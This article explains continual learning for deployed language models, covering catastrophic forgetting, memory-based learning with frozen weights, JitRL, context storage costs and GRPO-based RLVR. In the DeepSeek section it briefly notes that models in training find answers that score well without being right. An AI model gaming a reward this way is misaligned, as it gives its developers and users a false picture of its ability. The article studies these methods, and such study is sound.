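# Continual learning through automated post-training without scaling the underlying model

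## What it means for a deployed model to keep learning, and what counts as scaling

Continual learning is a system's ability to keep gaining knowledge and skills while in use, without losing what it already had. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, mostly lack this ability. Once released, a model stays the same until its developer replaces it, and the replacement often performs better partly because it is larger or was trained on more text. The question here is whether a released model could keep improving at its existing size, with AI systems instead of engineers running the further training. The answer depends partly on what counts as "scaling".

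### Weights, context and the stages of training

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Large models have billions of them. Training means repeatedly giving the network examples, measuring its error and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. The result of training is the final set of weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 explainer from the news site Transformer, therefore treats a snapshot of the weights as the whole of a model's knowledge.

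The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, producing the base model. All later training of the weights is post-training, which takes several forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The best-known version of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

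In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model tries a task several times, a program checks each attempt (for example, by running software tests or comparing a number with the correct answer), and the update makes the successful attempts more probable. Nobody has to write an example solution. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a year-end review that Willison (2025) excerpted, called RLVR the major new training stage of 2025. He observed that models trained this way on mathematics and code puzzles learned to break problems into intermediate steps without being shown how.

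A model's weights normally stop changing at deployment, but the contents of its context window still vary. The context window is the text the model can take in at one time, including instructions, documents and its own output so far. By early 2026, several models could hold one to two million tokens, according to Transformer. A model can adapt a good deal within that window, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, it will follow a company's date format after seeing a few examples. This doesn't change the weights, so the adaptation disappears with the session unless something saves it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Wolfe quotes in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, complains that "you're stuck with the abilities you get out of the box."

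### A coding agent's first six months

An agent is a model with tools that let it act, such as a terminal or a web browser, and a control program, often called a scaffold or harness. The control program determines what goes into the model's context, when to call the model and what to do with its output. An agent usually also has memory files, which it can write in one session and read in another.

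Suppose a software company puts a coding agent to work in January on a large, old codebase, built with an in-house configuration language that appears nowhere on the public internet. A human engineer hired the same day would know by June the odd place where the billing service rounds amounts, which set of tests fails at random, and which reviewer refuses any database change without a plan for undoing it. She would also be fluent in the configuration language and have some sense of which of her plans tend to go wrong. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) repeats a common remark from employers that new staff are not a net gain until six months in or later.

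By then the agent may have handled far more tickets than she has. But if its only lasting record is a file of notes, it begins each session in June with January's weights and whichever notes the control program loads. The file may well cover the rounding problem and the reviewer, but fluency in the configuration language is harder to write down.

### Three criteria for continual learning

A deployed system is an effective continual learner to the extent that it

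- constantly undergoes lasting updates while in use,
- gains useful knowledge and abilities efficiently from those updates, and
- does not catastrophically forget what it could already do.

Whether a system undergoes lasting updates is nearly a yes-or-no question, while the other criteria are matters of degree. Efficiency matters because the agent at the company will see a particular kind of outage only once or twice. The last criterion allows some forgetting, since people's skills also get rusty without use, but it rules out sharp losses, such as when an update teaches the agent the configuration language but ruins its ability to write database queries. This failure differs from losing a lesson when the session closes, because the update lasts but overwrites another skill.

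Nothing in these criteria says that the update must go into the weights. An agent has several parts that can change for good:

| Part | A lasting update in the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Further training on the past week's work changes how the model reads and writes the configuration language |
| Context window | One very long session keeps earlier work in view for weeks |
| Memory bank | The agent files a note on the rounding problem and retrieves it when billing comes up |
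| Control program | The agent now runs the unreliable tests three times before it reports a failure |
| Tools | The agent writes a script that checks configuration files and keeps it for later use |

Only the top row involves post-training. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a shift of research interest from the weights towards the other rows. The survey does not count letting a model search longer or sample more answers as continual learning, because this can improve the reply to one query but usually leaves the system unchanged afterwards.

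### Catastrophic forgetting

Changing a model's weights can damage what it learned earlier, a problem researchers found decades before language models. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit additions that involve a one (1 + 1 through 1 + 9, and 2 + 1 through 9 + 1). After it had learned them all, they trained it on the 17 that involve a two. After a single round of the new problems, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. Its performance fell sharply even on 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets.

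Their other experiment copied a 1959 study of human memory, in which people learned one list of paired items and then a second list with the same cues. After the same amount of study on the second list, people still got about half of the first list right, while the network's score was close to zero. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, stresses this contrast between gradual forgetting in people and catastrophic forgetting in the network. He adds that Roger Ratcliff soon found the same thing in networks of different sizes and types, and that the field generally credits these two papers with drawing its attention to the problem.

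When McCloskey and Cohen trained the network on both lists together, it learned them both, so the forgetting came from the order of training and not from a shortage of capacity. A network stores each fact across many weights, which it also uses for other facts. Training on new examples changes those shared weights to fit the new examples.

Hou and colleagues give the standard formal version, in which tasks arrive one after another. Lᵢ(θ) is the average error on task i of a network with weights θ. After k tasks, the learner should keep the sum L₁(θ) + L₂(θ) + … + Lₖ(θ) low. But at step k it has the data for task k and little or none of the earlier data, so ordinary training lowers the last term without preventing the others from rising.

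The underlying tension is the stability–plasticity dilemma: a learner must take in new information without letting it disrupt the old. A lookup table is perfectly stable, because adding an entry changes no others, but it cannot generalise to a case it does not contain. An ordinary neural network can generalise, but new training easily disrupts what it has already learned. The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still judged that deep networks almost completely lack the human ability to learn incrementally. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, thinks this judgement is out of date for large pretrained models. He points out that developers train these models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased the one before. His argument shows that forgetting is manageable when engineers plan the stages and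 choose the data. It is harder to manage when the data is whatever tickets arrive at one company, even with known remedies such as mixing old data into the new.

### The vendor's next release is a different problem

In a sense, vendors keep updating deployed models. Hou and colleagues note that vendors revise their models in successive versions, and that each round of post-training can erode what earlier rounds established. They point out that this makes the release cycle itself a continual-learning problem.

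If the vendor ships a new version in April, the agent becomes a better programmer for every customer but learns nothing about the billing service of the company in the example. The vendor also trains the model under different conditions from those the deployed agent learns in. The vendor can choose tasks that come with an automatic check, restart each one thousands of times from an identical state, and take its time testing the result before anyone relies on it. The deployed agent meets most situations only once. It cannot rewind a failed migration to try another approach, and often nobody tells it whether its work was good.

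Cursor Tab, which Patel cites, is a case in between. The model suggests edits as a programmer types and keeps learning from which suggestions users accept, across more than 400 million requests a day. This learning is lasting because it changes the weights. But all those requests serve one shared objective, and Patel had seen no shipped model that learns different kinds of things for different users. The company needs something closer to that, because the lessons from its own six months concern nobody else.

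Automated post-training, in which AI systems choose the data, tasks and method and run the training, could be used to prepare a vendor's next release or to help a deployed agent learn on the job. Success at the first is only partial evidence about the second, because it shows that AI systems can run the training process but not that they can find enough to train on in one company's tickets.

### Three readings of "without scaling"

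The simplest reading of "without scaling" is that the model keeps the same number of parameters, though borderline cases need a convention. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the main weights fixed and trains a small added set, often a hundredth of the model's size or less. This set can be merged into the main weights, which leaves the network exactly as large as before, so it is reasonable to count a small adapter as no growth. A design that adds a new module for every new task would count as scaling, because the model keeps growing. Hou and colleagues list progressive networks, an older method of this type, among those that reduce forgetting by isolating or expanding capacity.

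A stricter reading of "without scaling" rules out further pretraining as well as a larger model. Hou and colleagues describe work by Ibrahim and others in which models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters learned from large new bodies of text with almost no loss of performance on the original data. The models did not grow, but their gains came from more pretraining, so the result is little evidence of what post-training can do. The boundary can blur, since a model may also train on a company's documents by predicting the next token, as in pretraining but on a much smaller scale. It seems sensible to draw the line by the volume and breadth of the data, so that training on a few thousand internal documents counts as post-training and training on another trillion tokens of general text does not.

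The strictest reading of "without scaling" allows no growth in total compute. That would rule out any continual learning through post-training, because every weight update uses compute, and some use a lot. Suppose an RLVR task takes 20,000 tokens per attempt and training needs 16 attempts. At $10 per million tokens, generating those 320,000 tokens costs about $3, before any weight update. A billion such tasks would cost around $3 billion. Patel speculates about "dreaming", in which a model would build simulations of its workplace and practise in them, deliberately using an enormous amount of compute. He describes it as a possible fourth axis of scaling, alongside pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference-time compute.

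Automated post-training partly shifts scaling from pretraining to post-training. But a company that can improve its existing model by paying for more post-training doesn't have to wait for somebody to build a larger one. An informative test would hold the parameter count and pretraining fixed, and report the post-training compute used alongside any resulting gain.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a November 2026 result from Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues. They gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to graded practice answers, with the usual training tools switched off. The model's best edit to itself raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. This improvement involved no scaling, since the model had not grown or done further pretraining. But continual learning requires gains to accumulate,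 and here they did not, because every session started again from the original weights.

In the other experiment the article describes, a group at MIT had the large model GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of a small model's weights. The small model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The small model also stayed the same size, so the result satisfies the definition of "without scaling", but a fair report of such a result has to mention that a much stronger model made the edits.

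### Where people disagree

Patel argues that what a model learns on the job has to go into its weights, because a context that keeps growing with everything an agent has seen will not scale. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that existing training combined with in-context learning may be enough for most purposes, since a coding model already takes in through its context what a new engineer needs six months to learn. Another view is that automating RLVR is the decisive step, because only RLVR instils deep skills and people still build much of its practice material by hand. Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that a network with fixed weights cannot reproduce what a real learning algorithm does over millions of weight changes, so somebody has to build such an algorithm and run it. Lampinen leaves open whether notes, retrieval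 and further training together will be enough, or whether the hard boundary between context and weights has to be removed.

This is partly a disagreement about what the engineer in the example learned between January and June. If it was mostly information about the code, a model that can read all of the code can nearly match the engineer. Byrnes thinks the important part of long experience is new concepts that build on one another, and that a reader who lacks those concepts can't get them from any amount of notes. Learning the home-made configuration language could take just information or also new concepts, depending on how much it resembles languages in the model's pretraining data.

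## Learning through context and written notes, with the weights frozen

Before paying to retrain its coding agent, a company can leave the weights unchanged and have the agent keep better notes. Keeping notes needs no training hardware and cannot overwrite other skills in the weights, and an engineer can remove a bad lesson by deleting a line of text. Retraining is worth its cost only if it works better than keeping notes on the same tasks.

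### How an agent improves while its model stays the same

For each token a language model reads, every layer computes short lists of numbers, called keys and values, and stores them in a working memory called the KV cache. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys and takes in the values whose keys match best. Earlier text can therefore change the model's next action without changing any weights.

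Suppose the coding agent learns on Monday that the billing service rounds amounts in an odd place. To use this on Friday, the agent can keep the session open, add a line to its memory file, or save the whole episode in an external store and search it when a ticket mentions billing. If a long session fills the context window, the control program can ask the model for a summary and continue from that, but the summary may leave out the rounding. In each case, the agent has to record the lesson correctly, find it at the right moment and act on it.

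### Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning

A model may read a note and still ignore it. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gets around this with a method called JitRL, which uses past experience to change the probabilities of the agent's actions directly. JitRL does the calculations of reinforcement learning when the agent chooses an action, rather than during training.

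After each attempt at a task, a language model acting as evaluator reads the whole record and gives every step t a reward rₜ. The return of a step adds up the rewards from there on, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

The memory stores each step as a state, an action and a return. The state is a short description of the web page or game situation, since raw page code would make similar situations hard to match.

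At the next decision, the model proposes several actions and gives each a logit z, a raw score that a standard formula turns into a probability. JitRL retrieves the most similar stored states and calculates:

- V(s), the average return over all the retrieved steps,
- Q(s, a), the average return over the retrieved steps that took action a,
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage of action a over what the agent usually did there.

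It then shifts each logit to z′ = z + βA, where β sets the weight of past experience. An action with no history sometimes receives a small bonus so that the agent keeps trying new things early on. This bonus shrinks as the memory fills.

Li and colleagues prove that this addition exactly solves a standard reinforcement learning problem, which is to choose action probabilities π′ that maximize the expected advantage minus a penalty. The penalty is 1/β times the KL divergence, which measures how far π′ is from the model's original probabilities π. The solution is π′(a) ∝ π(a)·exp(βA), and taking logarithms gives the shift above. Ordinary training optimizes the same kind of objective through many small changes to the weights.

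In one example, an agent has to find customer reviews on a shop's administration site. The model scores "Catalog" at 0.90 and "Marketing" at 0.70, but the reviews are under Marketing. Past attempts change the scores to 0.40 for Catalog and 1.40 for Marketing. If these were the only two options, the probability of clicking Marketing would rise from 45% to 73%.

Li and colleagues tested JitRL with Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, giving the agent five tries at each task. On the fifth try, it succeeded 51.4% of the time, compared with 36.3% for the same model without memory and 43.0% for the model with past transcripts in its context. In the text adventure Zork 1, it scored 69 points in the last of 50 games, while the model without memory scored 10.

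Part of this gain comes from repeating the same tasks. When the agent could use only memories of other tasks, its average success rate still rose from 23.4% to 37.0% on the shopping site, but only from 37.3% to 38.7% on the code-hosting site. The logit shift also matters less than the memories. On the administration site, the model averaged 39.5% without memory, 48.4% with retrieved memories in its prompt and 52.3% with the logit shift, so prompting alone achieved about two thirds of the improvement.

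JitRL scored 60.0% on a held-out set, compared with 46.1% for WebRL, an agent that learned web tasks through weight updates. JitRL also cost less, at about $290 instead of $9,900. But WebRL used a different model, Llama 3.1 70B, so the gap in scores is weak evidence about which way of learning is better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that JitRL can only re-rank actions the model already proposes, which limits how much it can improve.

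### How much memory helped in 2026

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reports some of the largest gains. Its agent handled 97 simulated banking requests, four times each, and could always search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, the agent wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which it could look up later. With only a pass-or-fail verdict to learn from, Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as without memory. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often and solved 22 of the 84 requests it had never solved before. With the same corrections, the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

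The test conditions were favourable, since each request came back three more times after the agent had seen the answer. The researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system. A support desk that gets the same questions every week might see gains of this size, but a coding agent whose tickets are all different probably wouldn't. The rules did show one clear advantage over weight updates, because they still help when the model is replaced. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when it read the rules Sonnet 5 had collected, and Sonnet 5's rose by about 7 points when it read Mistral Large's.

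*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder case, where the tasks differ but share a hidden structure. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names, and a migration changes some of those names halfway through. Each system runs with and without its accumulated experience, and its gain is the difference in performance as a share of the improvement still possible.

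The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the plain transcript in context and no special memory, gained 25.4%. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2% at about the same cost. With GPT-5.4, a retrieval system called Mem0 matched the plain transcript (20.2% against 20.1%), while ACE, which maintains a written playbook, gained 8.6% at more than three times the price. Agents often held on to a wrong early conclusion about the database after feedback had contradicted it. But the sequences were only tens of problems long, which favours keeping the full transcript, whereas six months of tickets would not fit in context.

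*EvoMemBench* (2026), which compares 15 memory methods, likewise found that long context was highly competitive and that no single form of memory was best in every case. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later study that bears more directly on skills, ran five agent frameworks through long chains of dependent tasks. It found that updating an agent's saved state did not reliably improve its later work, and that better retention of facts and rules did not guarantee better coding or data analysis.

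High scores on long sequences of tasks can also be misleading. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), the best agent, which ran Claude Opus 5 and kept its notes from one task to the next, passed 47.7% of 600 professional assignments. That score reflects both what the agent learned during the assignments and what Opus 5 could already do.

### When written lessons do harm

Frozen weights rule out catastrophic forgetting inside the network, but an agent can still get worse as its notes accumulate. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it solved every time without memory. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it revise a file of general lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it drew its lessons from all the solutions in a single pass, it still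 solved all 19, so the repeated rewriting caused the decline.

Stronger models had the same trouble when they managed their own memory files. The figures below are percentages of puzzles solved in a longer version of the test.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

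Only Sonnet 5 ended above its starting point. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline partly to lessons that lose the conditions under which they were true. For example, the coding agent's lesson "rerun the billing tests if they fail, because they are unreliable" might become "rerun tests if they fail", and the agent would then ignore real bugs.

Other work has also found that memory can harm an agent's performance. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent reliably solved without memory but failed with it, and traced 52% of these failures to the agent following a stored item, which was most often wrong. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that remembered ways of checking work can give coding agents false confidence, so they run a superficial check and miss part of the specification.

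Zhang and colleagues found that keeping the raw episodes worked about as well as the summarising methods they tested, but they don't expect this to last, because raw histories grow without limit. *LifeMem* (2026) describes how searches of one such store begin to return irrelevant episodes as it fills up. *Hippo* (2026) found that accumulating experience without consolidating it can make an agent score lower than it does with no memory. So both constant rewriting and no rewriting can fail. The methods that helped in these papers are more selective. Hippo compares several attempts at the same task before it stores a lesson, and attaches explicit conditions for using it. The method in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* links each lesson to the evidence for it, and beat the agent without memory by 10.7 percentage points on average.

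### What a million tokens of context takes to store

Patel argues that an ever-growing context will not scale, partly because of the storage it needs. His example is Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers. For each token, every layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each, at two bytes per number. That makes 80 × 16 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 320 KB, per token. A million tokens of context would need roughly 320 GB, more than twice the 140 GB that the weights occupy.

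Llama 3 70B has 70 billion 16-bit weights and was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 0.075 bits of weights per token. The cache uses about 35 million times as much per token. Patel thinks pretraining's compression is useful in itself, since people also learn by keeping the main ideas and forgetting the exact wording.

The ratio overstates the problem for two reasons. First, the cache is computed from text that takes up only a few megabytes on disk, so an agent can store its notes as text and use the larger amount of memory only when it loads them. Second, Llama 3 is an older design, from April 2024. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model released that December, stores one compressed list of 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, which is about 70 KB per token, or 70 GB for a million tokens. The Cartridges method of Eyuboglu and colleagues (2025) trains a compact cache for a fixed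 set of documents, and matched ordinary context with about 39 times less memory. Each set of documents needs its own training run, but the model's weights stay fixed.

Reading the cache also costs money, because the model normally reads all of it for every token it writes. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on the essay *Prosaic Continual Learning*, estimated that $10 buys enough time on a current Nvidia chip to read 85 GB once for each of a million output tokens. At that rate, Llama's 320 GB would add about $38 per million output tokens and DeepSeek-V3's 70 GB about $8. Sparse attention, which reads only a selected part of the cache for each token, would lower the cost. Valuable work can therefore justify paying for a million tokens of working memory, but not for a cache that grows for years.

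### The case that notes are enough

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, written in early 2026, argues that such a cache is unnecessary. After each task, the agent would write a few short memories that stay in context permanently, along with detailed documentation to open when needed. In the essay's example, which uses invented but plausible numbers, the window holds a million tokens and a task needs 500,000, leaving 500,000 for memories. An agent that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each would fill that space in 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day, filling it would take 500 days.

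By then the vendor would probably have released a better model, which could take over the notes and condense them. The essay attributes the weak results so far to models being bad at writing notes for a fresh copy of themselves, which is hard because they have to guess what the copy will need to know. It suggests training for this directly. A model would finish a task and write notes, a new copy would attempt other tasks with those notes, and the reward would depend on the combined results, minus a penalty for length. Most of the follow-up tasks would be similar to the first, but some would be unrelated, so the model would also learn when to ignore its notes. The author had not tested this.

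The training idea is plausible, and it would penalise the kind of memory degradation that Zhang and colleagues measured. But the essay concedes that under its plan, real gains in intelligence come only with the next generation of models. Notes would give the company's agent information about the billing service, though the company would still have to wait for a new model to get greater ability. The question here is whether it can avoid that wait.

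### Can notes pass on a skill?

Patel does not believe that a model can accumulate new skills by passing itself notes. He compares this to a saxophone class in which each student tries the instrument once, writes down what went wrong and hands the page to the next student, who has also never played. The notes might become excellent, but each student would still be playing for the first time.

One reply is that notes work differently for a model. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out, in answer to a similar objection, that a person reads perhaps ten words a second and can hold only a sentence or so in mind, while a model can take in around 100,000 words a second and keep them all in view. This makes reading more like remembering. It doesn't fully answer Patel's point, because a saxophone student who knows exactly which finger was late can still make the same mistake again.

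The analogy is weaker for work the model can already do. A coding model has, in effect, already had years of practice and often lacks only local facts. The banking agent in *Learning on the Job* was in that position, and written rules helped it a lot. JitRL is a partial exception to the analogy, since it passes on a record of which actions worked, and the agent's play improved over 50 games. But the agent practised the same game each time and chose among moves the model would have suggested anyway.

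Nesov objects that a model can pick up the rules of chess from its context but can't learn to play like the best humans from a similar amount of experience. He regards most use of context as looking things up with skills the model already has, much like searching the web. He wants continual learning to produce deep skill specialised to the job, such as fluency in a theory that a research team is still inventing.

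The essay's author answered that Claude can play a newly invented game after reading the rules and some sample games, and could keep improving by writing down its mistakes. Nesov replied that the question is whether it would ever reach expert level, not whether it would improve at all. Neither offered measurements. The EvoLink-Bench results slightly support Nesov's view because they show that knowledge and capability don't always go together, but they concern particular memory systems and can't establish a limit on all of them. Nesov thinks context could hold such skills in principle, given a network that could carry a rich internal state forward, but he says nobody yet has a method that makes this work.

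### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Byrnes, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, gives a reason to expect a limit on what a model can learn with its weights frozen. He imagines a small network learning the video game Breakout from scratch, over a million rounds of play and weight updates. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, watches the whole process and learns to predict each move. Then its weights are frozen. To keep imitating the learner, the transformer would have to improve at the game as the learner does, which would require simulating the other network and all of its weight updates using only its own temporary activity. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could discover the learning algorithm and run it, but Byrnes thinks a real transformer can reproduce a few such updates at most, not millions.

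His second thought experiment is closer to the coding agent. A language model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that it could not solve tricky new problems in the subject. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and the model has to build that whole chain within the fixed number of layers it uses to produce each token. A human student changes as she reads the same books, so she finds the first chapter easy by the third week.

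One critic replied that a model can also build up ideas in stages. It can work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to its own way of reading, and build the next idea on that text. Each written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first, so a long chain of reasoning contains far more sequential steps than the network has layers. Byrnes answered that these explanations are just more textbook material, and that the model still reads them "with fresh eyes" at every token. They disagreed about whether any text could explain eigenvectors to such a model in a single pass. The critic thought reinforcement learning might teach models to write such text, but granted that the process could be messy and very inefficient. Byrnes said that nobody had run the linear algebra experiment.

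Another critic pointed to published agents that, through imitation, seem to have learned how to learn. Byrnes objected that a student that copies its teacher's winning strategy learns that strategy but not how to find one. The critic then agreed that the graph he had relied on did not show the student outperforming its teacher.

The most important reply for the company is that few jobs resemble inventing linear algebra. Byrnes accepts that pretraining covers so many concepts that a model can do a lot without new ones, and that it can imitate a person who has spent a month on an introductory course. On his account, notes should work for the rounding rule, the unreliable tests and a configuration language that resembles existing ones. They should fail where years of work have produced ideas that depend on one another and appear nowhere in the training data. This argument does not count against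 automated post-training, because Byrnes counts a program that keeps updating the weights as a real learning algorithm. But in the discussion under his essay, he predicts that language models left to themselves could not come up with useful new concepts and get them into their own weights. When a reader questioned this, he declined to argue and said that time would tell.

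## Getting a training signal from scarce real-world experience

If written notes can't make the coding agent fluent in the company's configuration language, the company might try to train that fluency into the weights with RLVR. RLVR requires tasks that can be restarted from the same state, enough computing power to attempt each one many times, and a program that scores the attempts. The model also has to succeed at some attempts and fail at others. A copy of a software repository with one feature missing and a set of hidden tests can meet all these conditions, but much of the agent's real work meets only some of them.

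### How GRPO turns attempts into an update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm, compares a model's attempts at the same task with one another. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese lab DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model, gives the recipe. For each question, the model writes a group of G answers, and a program gives each answer a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then calculates the advantage of each answer over the group:

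Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at repairing a configuration file, and two of them pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives each passing attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The update makes every token in the passing attempts more probable and every token in the failing ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages. An unnecessary step in a passing attempt therefore gets the same credit as the step that fixed the file, and only comparison over many attempts can distinguish them. The formula also limits how far a single update can change the probabilities, and it penalises KL divergence from an earlier copy of the model.

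DeepSeek's model generated about 5.3 million answers during training, with 16 answers per question and 32 questions per step over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, with no example solutions and no change in the model's size. The rewards came from simple rules, such as whether the final answer matched the known one or the code passed its test cases. DeepSeek didn't use a neural network to judge reasoning tasks, because in large training runs models tend to find answers that score well without being right.

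### Why unanimous groups teach nothing

If all eight repairs fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then has no difference between successful and failed attempts to learn from.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show how the training signal from a group of attempts depends on how many succeed. For pass/fail rewards with k successes in G attempts, they prove that GRPO's update is a direction from the failed attempts towards the successful ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(k(G − k))/G. In a group of eight, this multiplier is 0.5 when four attempts succeed, 0.33 when one does, and zero when none or all do.

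If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that all G attempts in a group get the same score is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With 16 attempts, this almost never happens at p = 0.5, but it happens 85% of the time at p = 0.01. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would have identical scores and so provide no training signal. Larger groups help, but harder tasks need much larger ones. Getting 95% of the signal from an unlimited group takes 11 attempts for a task with a 50% success rate and 69 for one with a 5% success rate.

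*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several workarounds for unanimous groups. DAPO discards them and samples others, while GRESO tries to predict which tasks will produce them and skips those tasks. Both save computing power when tasks are plentiful, but they are little use to a company whose one important outage is a task the agent always fails. RL-ZVP instead builds an update from the model's uncertainty at each token. This lets training continue, but the uncertainty doesn't indicate which repair would have worked.

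### How much a pass or fail can convey

The same limit appears when one measures the reward as information. Patel's earlier essay *bits per sample* points out that a pass/fail result can convey at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

which is the uncertainty about the result before it arrives. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at p = 0.1 and about 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. At a 1% success rate, 16 attempts at a task therefore convey at most 1.3 bits in total. If each attempt takes 20,000 tokens, the model has to write 320,000 tokens to get them.

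When a model succeeds with probability p, showing it the right answer conveys −log₂ p bits, so the answer conveys more when success is rare (6.6 bits at p = 0.01). In pretraining, the model is shown the right answer at every token. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in his essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that a token can supply up to 16 bits early in pretraining and a few bits later on. Patel adds that raising a success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 probably takes about as much compute as raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A model that starts near zero would therefore spend most of its training in a range where the reward conveys almost no information and a rare success causes a sudden, noisy change to the weights.

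These figures make it puzzling that RLVR works at all. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that models often improve a great deal within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten. The essay suggests this is because most of the information in pretraining concerns incidental matters such as the exact wording of a sentence, whereas all the information in a reward concerns success at the task. As evidence, it cites experience that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning supplies a signal at every token. The essay presents this explanation as speculation, and the comparison doesn't rule out others. Like Patel, it holds that the model must already succeed at a reasonable rate before reward training starts.

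The company's agent is therefore a good candidate for RLVR if it writes valid configuration files a fifth of the time. If it never writes one, it isn't a good candidate unless training on easier tasks can get it to start. Whether post-training can add abilities that the base model lacks entirely is a separate dispute.

The bound applies only to the reward, but a day's work gives the agent much more information, including error messages and perhaps a reviewer's explanation of what it did wrong. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur starting her second company, who learned very little of what she knows from whether her first one succeeded or failed. RLVR doesn't use most of this information, but other methods can train on it without a reward.

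### Why the task has to be replayable

Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per unit of experience. Patel estimates that current models are about a millionth as sample-efficient as humans during training, and in *The data black hole at the center of AI* he attributes most recent progress to more and better data. A developer can tolerate this inefficiency because it pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. A company with one agent and six months of tickets has much less data to learn from.

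Patel thinks this explains why a domain has to be replayable as well as verifiable. In June 2026, he wrote that models were improving much more slowly at operating ordinary software than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether the right item was ordered or the tax return submitted. His explanation was that a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a repository, but they can't all try the same checkout on Amazon, which would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of Gmail or Slack instead, though this took a lot of labour at the time. He expected fast progress once models could build accurate copies themselves.

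Making copies of software won't help with the harder cases. To learn to win lawsuits by RLVR, a model would have to argue the same case many times before the same judge and jury. To learn to build a business, it would have to restart the business in the same market many times, varying one decision at a time. The result may take years to arrive, and by then the world has changed. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the problem of reset-free, non-stationary environments, and it remains open.

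Long tasks are a problem even when they can be replayed. According to Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, models in 2025 were writing 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer in training, while the next, more ambitious tasks would take 1 million to 100 million. A single reward would have to cover all those tokens, and harder problems tend to allow fewer parallel attempts.

Jobs also require many small skills that matter to only one employer. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification was easy to train. Patel argues that people are valuable because they don't need a separate training pipeline for each small task, such as learning to read slides the way one laboratory prepares them.

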